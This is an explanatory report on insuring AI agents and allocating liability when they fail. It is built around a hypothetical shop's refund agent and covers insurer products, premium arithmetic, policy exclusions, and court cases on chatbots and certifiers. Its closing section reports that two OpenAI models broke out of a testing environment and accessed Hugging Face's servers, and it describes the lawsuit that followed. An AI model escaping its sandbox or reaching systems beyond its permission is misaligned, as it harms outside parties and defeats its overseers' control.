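| Insurance with a performance trigger | An error rate above 0.5% | Insurer | $50,000, up to the policy limit |
| Liability insurance | A legal claim by someone else | Insurer | Nothing, unless the shop has a claim against an insured vendor |

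### How Munich Re's aiSure works

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, sold its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. It now sells this kind of cover under the name aiSure. Munich Re's *aiSure™* recommends it for small, frequent losses that add up, which is a fair description of wrong refunds. For a vendor, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The vendor and Munich Re choose one task and define failure. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* asks for a single specified task and a clear limit on the inputs. For the refund agent, the task might be requests under $500, and a failure might be any decision that experienced staff would reverse.
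2. Munich Re examines how the vendor built the model and keeps it up to date, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*.
3. It uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform and how badly. A more robust model gets a lower premium.
4. The parties agree on a threshold. Mosaic, an insurer that offers up to €15 million of cover with Munich Re, sets one for each model, based on the guarantee the vendor has given its customer (The Royal Gazette quotes Mosaic's head of AI underwriting).
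5. The vendor offers its customers the guarantee.
6. If the model misses the threshold and a customer loses money, Munich Re covers the loss.

Companies can also insure AI they use themselves. In an example from Munich Re's *aiSelf*, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and Munich Re pays when the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Munich Re also sells a version of aiSure that covers lawsuits, such as those over discrimination.

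The threshold needs careful wording. Suppose the shop's staff measure the error rate by checking 300 random decisions a month, and the guarantee pays whenever more than 0.5% are wrong. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 0.5% would trigger payment in 44% of months, because the sample would contain two or more mistakes. If payment required at least five mistakes, as in the trial described earlier, that agent would trigger it in about 2% of months, and an agent with a 3% error rate would trigger it in about 95%.

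The contract should also say whether a missed threshold triggers payment for every mistake or only for those above the limit. If it covers every mistake, the shop gets nothing for 50 wrong refunds in a month but $10,200 for 51. Both sides then have a strong reason to argue over a single refund, so an independent party should count the mistakes.

When a vendor builds its agent on another company's model, Munich Re may also pause the cover, move the threshold or change the price if that model gets worse or the insurer expects it to. The shop should therefore ask whether the vendor's guarantee continues if the insurance behind it stops.

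### Armilla, Testudo and AIUC

Armilla and Testudo sell policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and those insurers carry the risk. AIUC sells insurance alongside its certificates. All three mainly offer liability insurance written for AI:

| Seller | What triggers payment | Highest advertised limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Claims over AI errors, outputs and agents' mistakes, and some regulatory investigations | $25 million in total, and $5 million per model |
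| Testudo | Claims over AI-generated output | $9.25 million |
| AIUC | Failure of an insured agent | $50 million |

Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives an example close to the refund case. A retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer does not have, customers sue for the promised money, and the insurance covers the settlement and legal costs above the deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears). If the chatbot had paid those customers directly, the retailer would have lost the same money without being sued. Armilla's description of its cover for AI errors mentions only other people's financial losses, so a retailer could not count on it to cover refunds paid in error.

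Some of Armilla's policies also use a performance measure. In another of its examples, a purchasing agent's order accuracy falls below an agreed level, the agent sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers, and the insurance pays the clients' claims. Armilla also insures vendors' performance warranties, which would suit the shop better.

Testudo's policy covers legal costs and damages, according to FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*. AIUC uses its audit results to decide whether to offer cover and what to charge, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025). ElevenLabs' voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories before the company got cover.

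Buyers can learn much less about what these policies exclude. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions. By their count, AIUC's public materials advertise cover for 44 of the threats, Armilla's for 30, Testudo's for 22 and aiSure's for 12. They warn that these counts reflect marketing, because the wording of signed policies is generally not public, and that actual cover is probably narrower. One known gap is in an AI extension to the insurer AXA XL's cyber policy. CSIS notes that it covers companies that develop or run their own generative AI models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. The shop uses such a service, so the extension would not cover it.

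### Pricing the refund agent

If the refund agent gets 0.1% of requests wrong, the shop can expect 10 wrong refunds a month, costing $2,000, though the actual cost will usually vary by chance between about $800 and $3,200. An insurer that covers 1,000 such shops can expect to pay $2 million a month. If the mistakes are independent, above-average losses at some shops will largely offset below-average losses at others, and the total will usually stay within $40,000 of that figure. The insurer can therefore charge each shop $2,000 a month, plus a share of the insurer's own costs, and be fairly sure it can pay the claims.

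Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and an update raises the failure rate to 5% for a month. Each shop makes 500 wrong refunds and loses $100,000. The insurer's total payout rises from $2 million to $100 million. Insurers call these correlated losses because one cause produces them all.

If a bad update comes once in ten years, the insurer can expect to pay an average of $33.8 million a year, but $122 million in the year of the update. It must have the missing $88 million available at all times, and the investors who provide that money want a return. With a 10% return and $500 a month per shop for running costs, the premium would be:

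| Part of the premium | Per shop per month |
|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong refunds | $2,000 |
| Average cost of bad updates | $817 |
| Return on the $88 million reserve | $735 |
| Selling policies and handling claims | $500 |
| Total | about $4,050 |

The premium is about twice the shop's ordinary losses. If bad updates came every five years instead, the premium would be about $4,800. Nobody has enough history to know which figure is closer to correct, so a cautious insurer would charge more than either or refuse coverage.

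A shop that can afford to lose $2,000 a month has little reason to insure against that loss. It would do better to bear the first $10,000 of each month's losses and insure the rest. This coverage is the most useful kind for shops but the hardest for an insurer to provide, because ordinary months would produce almost no claims and a bad update would produce $90 million of them at once.

### When pooling stops working

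Signing up more shops doesn't help the insurer if they all use the same model. With 10,000 shops, an ordinary month would cost $20 million and a bad month $1 billion. Spreading the shops over several models would help. If the 1,000 shops were divided equally among three models that failed at different times, the worst month would cost about $35 million. Bad months would come three times as often, so the average cost would not change, but the insurer would need a much smaller reserve. However, there are few models to choose from, and rival models sometimes make the same mistakes.

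Insurers usually cover large losses with reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The refund insurer might keep the first $10 million of a month's losses and pay a reinsurer to take the next $90 million. A reinsurer can afford such promises because the disasters it covers are usually unrelated, such as a hurricane in Florida and an earthquake in Japan. But if it has made the same promise to five insurers whose customers all use one model, it could owe $450 million after a single faulty update. Leung and colleagues found no product that publicly offered to cover losses that build up across policyholders in this way.

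The insurer could instead use the right to pause cover that Munich Re describes. If it noticed the fault after three days and suspended the cover, it would owe about $10 million, and the shops would bear any further losses. If warned quickly, the shops could switch the agent off and send requests to staff, but a shop that missed the warning could lose another $90,000. The shops could also try to recover their losses from the model's developer, but the developer's contracts probably cap what it owes.

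A severe event could cause losses far beyond refunds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report that AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, describes a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The scenario is not a forecast, and AIUC would benefit from higher demand for AI insurance.

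### The insurability test

Insurers often judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI:

| Criterion | The question for an insurer |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Do losses happen by chance? |
| Maximum possible loss | Can the insurer survive the worst case? |
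| Average loss | Is the usual claim a manageable size? |
| Loss frequency | Do losses happen often enough to estimate a rate? |
| Information asymmetry | Does the customer know much more than the insurer? |
| Adequate premiums | Is there a price that both sides will accept? |
| Coverage limits | Is the maximum payment high enough to be useful? |
| Public policy | Is the insurance consistent with society's values? |
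| Legal permissibility | Does the law allow it? |

In its summary, the Geneva Association, a think tank, identifies maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the most serious problems. It stresses that the ratings are subjective and open to debate.

Leung and colleagues rate some risks as more insurable than the Geneva Association does, partly because they rate each danger separately, while the Association rates generative AI as a whole. Using a six-part version of the test, they rate invented facts and the gradual decline of a model's performance as insurable on all six counts, and a failure at a major model developer as uninsurable on three. Separate ratings are more useful for a case like the refund agent, because ten wrong refunds a month are about as insurable as shoplifting, but a faulty update that hits every shop at once is harder to insure.

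Information asymmetry causes two problems. The first, adverse selection, is Akerlof's lemons problem, except that the buyer knows more than the seller. Suppose an insurer covers vendors' guarantees to repay all wrong refunds, and cannot tell good agents, whose mistakes cost $10,000 a month, from bad ones, whose mistakes cost $60,000. If equal numbers of each apply, the insurer has to charge at least $35,000 a month per agent. Good vendors would rather pay for their own mistakes, so only bad vendors buy, and the price rises to $60,000. The Geneva Association's survey of companies found hints of this pattern. Companies that had already had serious AI incidents were more interested in insurance, as were heavy users, though heavy users also have more to insure.

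The second, moral hazard, is the temptation to take less care once someone else pays for the damage. The good vendor spends $35,000 a month more on engineering and testing than the bad one, which prevents $50,000 of wrong refunds. If an insurer pays more than 30% of each loss and charges the same premium whatever the vendor does, the extra work saves the vendor less than $35,000, and the vendor makes more money by cutting it.

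Insurers can reduce both problems by making customers bear part of each loss or by charging according to measured performance. Munich Re and AIUC take the second approach, which works only if their measurements predict the losses they cover.

### Silent cover and the retreat from it

Many AI losses may fall under policies that never mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. For example, a general liability policy that covers injuries may cover one caused by a chatbot's advice because nothing in the policy excludes it. According to Rosanes, AIUC's report puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in such policies. The insurers did not charge for that risk, and policyholders cannot be sure they would be paid.

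Insurers are now addressing AI explicitly in their policies, as they did with hacking about 20 years ago. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, the part of the data company Verisk that produces the standard American forms, introduced form CG 40 47, which an insurer can add to a general liability policy. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, the form excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes two narrower forms. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, and CG 35 08 excludes AI-related injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and finished work.

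The CG 40 47 exclusion would make little difference to wrong refunds, because general liability insurance covers injury and damage, not money paid by mistake. It could matter a great deal to the customer whose heater caught fire after the agent told her it was safe. The insurer would cite the agent's advice and refuse to pay, and the shop would reply that a faulty heater caused the fire. Lyons expects a new generation of disputes over how broadly the exclusions apply.

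A W. R. Berkley filing quoted by CSIS would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a customer accused it of using AI. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers by April. On 10 July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

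These figures show how many insurers want the option to exclude AI, not how many policies already exclude it. AIG, for instance, filed for an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI. Some are discussing exclusions, though, for failures that hit many companies at once and for expensive decisions by an agent that works as designed. A cyber policy may not cover such decisions anyway, because most require a security event such as a break-in. The refund agent has the shop's permission to make payments, so a wrong refund involves no break-in.

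Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers are narrowing AI cover independently in different kinds of policy, which can leave losses that no policy covers. The shop should ask its broker which of its policies would cover each of a wrong refund, a leaked address and an injury after bad advice, and get the answers in writing before the next renewal.

### Whether insurers make AI safer

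Supporters of AI insurance hope that insurers will demand precautions, as they did with fire. Fire insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories' early work and, in 1896, founded the National Fire Protection Association. CSIS credits the association with writing much of the model safety code that American states and cities adopt. Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set premiums accordingly. Car insurers began funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

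Governments helped insurers achieve this. Fire codes have legal force only because governments adopt them, and Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory 32 years before the institute opened. Inspectors can also examine a sprinkler directly, and it will probably still be in place a year later.

The cyber insurance market offers a less encouraging precedent. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers largely failed to improve security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for shallow precautions and enforced them unevenly. They also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

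CSIS argues that this happened because cyber insurers never learned to inspect their customers' systems, share incident data or agree on auditable standards. This is plausible, but better tools might not have been enough. Suppose one insurer requires a 25-hour test of a refund agent and a rival asks only for a two-page form. Many vendors will choose the form, especially if the premiums are similar. The rival will eventually pay for more wrong refunds, but it may win several years of business before its losses lead it to tighten its requirements.

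Insuring AI resembles insuring against fire in some respects and against hacking in others. An insurer can measure a refund agent's mistakes every month and quickly adjust the premium as performance changes. It has much less information when it insures against a rare failure of a model it cannot examine. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers cannot evaluate the most advanced models because releases are restricted and public benchmarks are outdated.

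Insurers are therefore more likely to improve safety where losses are frequent and measurable, provided that their policies cover those losses.

### The loss records so far

Insurers normally set prices from years of claims, but they have few claims from AI. CSIS cites several counts of incidents and lawsuits:

- The Stanford AI Index recorded 362 AI-related incidents in 2025, 55% more than in 2024.
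- Testudo's data show that the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025.
- Wolfe Research estimated that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year.

None of these counts gives a failure rate, because none includes the number of AI systems in use. If incidents rose by 55% while use doubled, the average system became safer. Lawsuit counts also cover only the harms people sue over. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that only deploy AI barely appear. The shop is one of those businesses, and wrong refunds that nobody complains about would not appear in any such record.

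Known losses involving AI vary enormously. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave misleading advice. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to criminals who used deepfake video to impersonate executives, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Because these cases have almost nothing in common besides AI, their average would be useless for pricing insurance for a refund agent.

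Some insurance professionals have already seen claims or losses that are not public. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five said their clients had suffered AI-related losses, Rosanes reports. If insurers did not share these records, each would have too few to work with.

CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standardised reports instead of waiting for insurers to collect them. A useful report on refund agents would give the number of decisions, how many staff checked, how many were wrong, what the mistakes cost and which version of the model made them. Insurers need the version because losses from an old model may be a poor guide to losses from a new one, and because it would let them recognise that 1,000 separate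 claims came from the same update.

Insurers can fill some of the gap with simulations, which the Geneva Association calls promising. They could run the refund agent on thousands of old requests and estimate its ordinary losses quite well. But to simulate the next bad update, they would have to guess about a model that does not exist yet.

### Government backstops

Private insurers have withdrawn from other risks that could produce enormous losses at once, and governments have stepped in. CSIS gives three examples. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 supported insurance for American nuclear plants. Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs drove reinsurers out of the market for terrorism cover in London. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks.

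Under a similar arrangement for AI, companies would bear small losses themselves, insurers and reinsurers would pay for larger ones, and the government would pay for losses above a very high threshold. The $100 million refund loss would probably be paid by private insurers, who already provide multibillion-dollar cover for some other risks. The government's share would matter in something like the $100 billion scenario. For comparison, CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks.

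CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a backstop but introduce it in stages. It acknowledges that AI is harder to cover than nuclear power. America has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. It is also clear which plant failed after a nuclear accident, but officials would have to decide which of many thousands of losses a faulty AI update caused. Even in the refund example, about 10 of each shop's 500 wrong refunds would have happened without the update.

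A backstop also creates moral hazard. If taxpayers cover the worst losses for free, developers and insurers have less reason to prevent them. The government could charge for the protection in advance or recover its payments from the industry afterwards. But to set a fair charge in advance, it would need the data that private insurers lack.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests catastrophe bonds as another source of money, alongside a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Hurricane bonds can use wind speed as the trigger. An AI bond would need an equally clear measure, such as total insured losses from one named model, and someone both investors and insurers trust to calculate it.

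## Liability when an AI agent fails

Liability insurance pays only when someone has a valid legal claim against a defendant. When an AI agent causes harm, the possible defendants are the business that deployed it, the vendor that built it, the company behind the underlying model and perhaps the verifier that approved it. Courts have decided few cases about agents, so much of the guidance on who is liable has to come from older rulings about other products.

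The customer whose heater caught fire after the refund agent told her it was safe suffered $100,000 of damage to her home. Most of the rules that follow help her far more than they help the shop that pays a $200 refund by mistake, because she lost property and the shop loses only money.

### The shop

The customer dealt with the shop, so she would probably sue it first. The best-known decision on this kind of claim is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

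Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the reduced fare.

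The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

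Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and 812.02 with interest and fees. (The tribunal's sums contain two $10 slips, both in the airline's favour.)

By the same reasoning, the shop could not avoid liability by blaming its agent for the advice about the heater or by pointing to a correct safety page elsewhere on its site. The customer would still have to prove that she kept using the heater because of the agent's reply, and that this caused the fire.

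Business Law Today notes that a tribunal, not a court, decided *Moffatt*. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling does not settle how much testing counts as reasonable care. A shop that had tested its agent on 3,000 conversations and regularly checked live replies could argue that one bad answer did not prove carelessness.

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a 2025 California law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, which was Air Canada's main argument. Defendants can still argue that they took proper care or that the harm would have happened anyway.

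### The vendor and the model's developer

The customer has no contract with the vendor or the developer of the underlying model, so she would have to sue them in tort, the part of the law that covers harm whether or not the parties have a contract.

One route is negligence, which requires her to show that the defendant took too little care and that this caused her loss. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

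*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the chance of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose the vendor could pass every message about smoke, burning or electric shocks to a person for $2,000 a year. If the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $100,000 fire, the expected loss is $5,000 and the vendor should have paid for the precaution. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $1,000 and the formula excuses the vendor. Nobody may know which figure is right, which makes the vendor's test results and complaint records important evidence.

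The other route is strict product liability, under which the customer has to prove that a product was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. An agent's defect can be hard to identify, because an agent that gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations may still be as good as any on the market. Many American courts expect the victim of a bad design to show that a reasonable alternative existed, so she would again have to argue about what precaution the vendor should have taken.

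American courts have let some claims against AI companies go ahead. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to sue Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in its design. Both rulings came before anyone had proved the facts.

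Neither route would normally help the shop recover the money it wrongly refunded. Courts are reluctant to award compensation in tort for purely financial loss, especially between businesses that could have covered that loss in a contract.

### The new European rules

European Union law now clearly treats software as a product. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the new directive covers. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent released earlier stays under the old rules until its vendor substantially modifies it.

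Only natural persons can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of personal data files, and damage to property that they did not use exclusively for work. The heater customer could therefore claim for the damage to her home, but the shop could not claim for the wrong refunds because it is a company and has lost only money.

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. Courts must also presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them:

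- The product was defective, if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- The defect caused the damage, if the damage is typical of that defect.
- The product was defective, or the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely.

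The last presumption could matter most for AI. The customer cannot explain why a language model called a burning heater safe, and its developer may not be able to either. Under this presumption, she might only need to show that a defect probably existed.

The vendor could argue that its agent's reply was bad information, not a defective product. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not defective merely because a health column in it gave harmful advice. The customer could answer that a newspaper only prints a columnist's advice, whereas the agent's software produced the reply, so the fault lay in how the software worked. Her answer seems stronger, but no court has had the chance to apply the new directive to an agent.

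A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims outside product liability, including claims by companies. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whom the product liability rules don't cover therefore depend on each country's ordinary law of negligence.

### How contracts move the loss

The shop has to rely on its contract with the vendor to recover the loss from a wrong refund. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the shop pays $40,000 a month, the cap is $480,000. An agent that gets 3% of requests wrong instead of 0.5% costs the shop an extra $600,000 a year, so even a successful claim would leave it $120,000 short.

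The shop may have no claim at all, which would be a bigger problem for it than the cap. Many AI contracts provide the service "as is", with no warranty that its output will be accurate. If the vendor never promised an error rate, 300 wrong refunds in a month may not breach the contract.

Vendors also offer indemnities, promises to cover claims that outsiders bring against the business using the agent. In AI contracts these mainly cover intellectual property claims, such as one that the agent copied someone's text. They would not cover the heater customer's claim, so the shop could owe her $100,000 and recover nothing from the vendor. The shop should ask for an indemnity against injury and property damage, a warranty with a stated error rate, and a separate, higher liability cap for both.

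A vendor that agrees to such terms can get caught between two contracts. Suppose it promises 200 shops that it will repay wrong refunds, and pays the model's developer $1,000 a month for each shop's traffic. A faulty model update then raises the error rate from 0.1% to 5% for a month:

| Contract | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra refunds the vendor owes the shops (200 × $98,000) | $19.6 million |
| Most it can recover from the developer under a twelve-month cap (200 × $12,000) | $2.4 million |
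| Loss left with the vendor | $17.2 million |

Few small vendors could survive that loss. The caps do not bind the heater customer, who signed neither contract, and the EU directive bars companies from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people. But the customer cannot collect from a bankrupt vendor. Anyone in her position will look for another defendant with money, and the firm that certified the agent is an obvious candidate.

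### A magazine's seal of approval

The California Court of Appeal's *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969) shows when a company that approves someone else's product can owe a duty to the buyer. Hanberry bought a pair of shoes in March 1966, slipped in them on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine that included the statement "We satisfy ourselves that products advertised in Good Housekeeping are good ones". Hanberry alleged that Hearst had taken money for the advertising and the use of its seal, and had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

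The trial court dismissed her claims against Hearst. The appeals court revived the claim for negligent misrepresentation, reasoning that Hearst had lent its reputation to the sale for its own profit and could foresee that buyers would rely on its seal, sometimes more than on the seller's statements. The court held that Hearst therefore had to use ordinary care in issuing the seal, even though it had no contract with the buyers.

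Hearst raised two defences that an AI certifier might also try. It argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, but the court answered that Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested expert whose opinion buyers should trust. Hearst also pointed out that the seal promised only a replacement or refund, but the court held that this promise did not limit Hearst's liability for an injury caused by its own carelessness.

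The court refused to go further and make Hearst strictly liable. At most, the seal implied that Hearst had examined samples and found the design and materials satisfactory, so it would be unfair to make Hearst pay for a single pair with a manufacturing defect. The court decided only that Hanberry could pursue her claim. She still had to prove that Hearst had been careless and that the shoes were unreasonably slippery.

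Later California cases limited certifiers' liability. In one, decided by the Court of Appeal in 2021, a shopper had sued American Humane for certifying chicken as humanely raised. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc*, the negligent certification claim failed because the shopper had suffered no physical injury. The law firm Severson explains that people can also sue over false information supplied for business purposes, but only if they belong to a limited group whom the supplier meant to inform.

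### The certifier of the PIP implants

A much larger case arose in Europe. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, the private organisation whose approval it needed to sell them. In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone. PIP went bankrupt, and patients sued TÜV Rheinland.

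One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who asked the German courts for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and had never inspected its business records. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to do. The court found no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or read business records, but it held that a notified body with evidence of a possible problem must take all the steps needed to deal with it. It added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left each country to decide when patients could claim compensation. Schmitt then lost in Germany because the lower court had found no breach of duty.

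In *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, made German law more favourable to patients. A health insurer sought €50,287 for operations on 26 women. The court rejected a claim based on the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland, because PIP had signed it to get its products onto the market and patients had not relied on TÜV Rheinland's work, which they could not see, when choosing their implants. But it held that a tort claim was possible, because the rules on medical devices protect individual patients. It sent the case back for a decision on whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless.

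The court's reasoning also bears on the conflict of interest that arises when certifiers are paid by their clients. If only the manufacturer could sue, a certifier would risk a lawsuit for being too strict but never for being too lenient. Liability to patients gives the certifier a reason not to be too lenient.

French courts examined the facts more closely. In one set of claims, a court ruled against the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, in 2013, an appeal court reversed that judgment, and France's highest court reopened the case in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In a separate set, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first French appeal court to hold the certifier liable, and admitted the claims of 13,456 women.

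The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP hid its purchases of the unapproved gel but did not falsify its records for the approved gel, and the auditors acknowledged checking the purchasing department. They should have noticed that purchases did not match production and made a surprise visit, or asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

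The Cour de cassation rejected part of the award because the appeal judges had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have spotted it in November 2004. It sent the question of compensation to another appeal court, in Lyon.

An AI auditor could face a similar mismatch. Suppose the vendor's certificate covers an agent built on one particular model. The auditor checks the vendor's bills and finds no payments for that model all year, although the agent handled 120,000 requests for the shop. The vendor has evidently switched models, and an auditor who renewed the certificate without asking about the switch would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland.

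### AI certifiers, benchmark publishers and rating sites

An AI certifier that charges vendors and lets them display its badge resembles *Good Housekeeping*. The heater customer probably never saw the badge on the shop's agent, so she could not claim to have relied on it herself. But the rule quoted in *Hanberry* also covers third persons whom the certifier should expect its false information to endanger. If the shop used the agent because of a carelessly issued certificate about dangerous advice, she might have a claim based on the shop's reliance. The German tort claim did not require reliance on the certificate, but it depended on a law that made certification compulsory to protect patients, and no such law covers refund agents.

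The shop relied on the certificate, but because it lost only money, it would also have to show that the certifier meant to inform a limited group that included the shop. A report addressed to the shop would be better evidence of this than a public badge.

Benchmark publishers are less exposed to liability. A university team that posts scores on a public leaderboard usually takes no money from vendors and does not recommend buying the agents. Its exposure would grow if it charged a fee, called agents "safe for customer service" and licensed a logo. Publishing a score in good faith from a flawed benchmark would not by itself prove carelessness, but ignoring a proven flaw for a year might.

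Rating sites mostly publish other people's opinions, and American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users write. Courts reached similar results in older cases about print. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal held that a magazine was not liable for a product when it had merely carried an advertisement for it. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989), the same court rejected a claim over a travel guide that listed a motel where an attacker shot a guest dead, because the guide had made no statement about the motel's security. A site that awarded a "verified safe" badge would lose much of this protection, because the badge would be the site's own statement.

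If courts applied the Californian cases to AI, the results might look like this:

| Verifier | Heater customer's claim | Shop's claim for wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier paid by the vendor | Possible, if a careless certificate led the shop to use the agent | Weak, unless the certifier meant the shop to rely on its report |
| Benchmark publisher | Unlikely, unless it endorsed the agent for this use | Weak |
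| Rating site | Very unlikely for users' reviews, possible for the site's own badge | Very weak |

Disclaimers protect certifiers most when they are specific. A general notice that a certificate is "for information only" conflicts with the purpose of selling it, and *Hanberry* suggests that it might not block an injury claim. A statement that the certifier tested version 3.1 for data leaks, but did not test its safety advice, is more effective because it would be unreasonable to rely on that certificate for advice about heaters. The shop can also see from such a statement what it still has to test.

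### Harm to strangers

Some victims of AI agent failures have no connection with the agent's owner, customers or certificate. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data (Law360, *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*). No contract governed who should pay for such an intrusion.

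Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI, before Hugging Face had filed one, in a California court on 29 September. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off its models' cyber safeguards and gave them tasks they could not solve in the intended way. The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without permission. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

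LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek court orders but not damages. A private claimant must have lost money or property, and LASST argues that the incident forced it to divert staff and resources. A court might find this loss too indirect, while Hugging Face would have a more obvious one.

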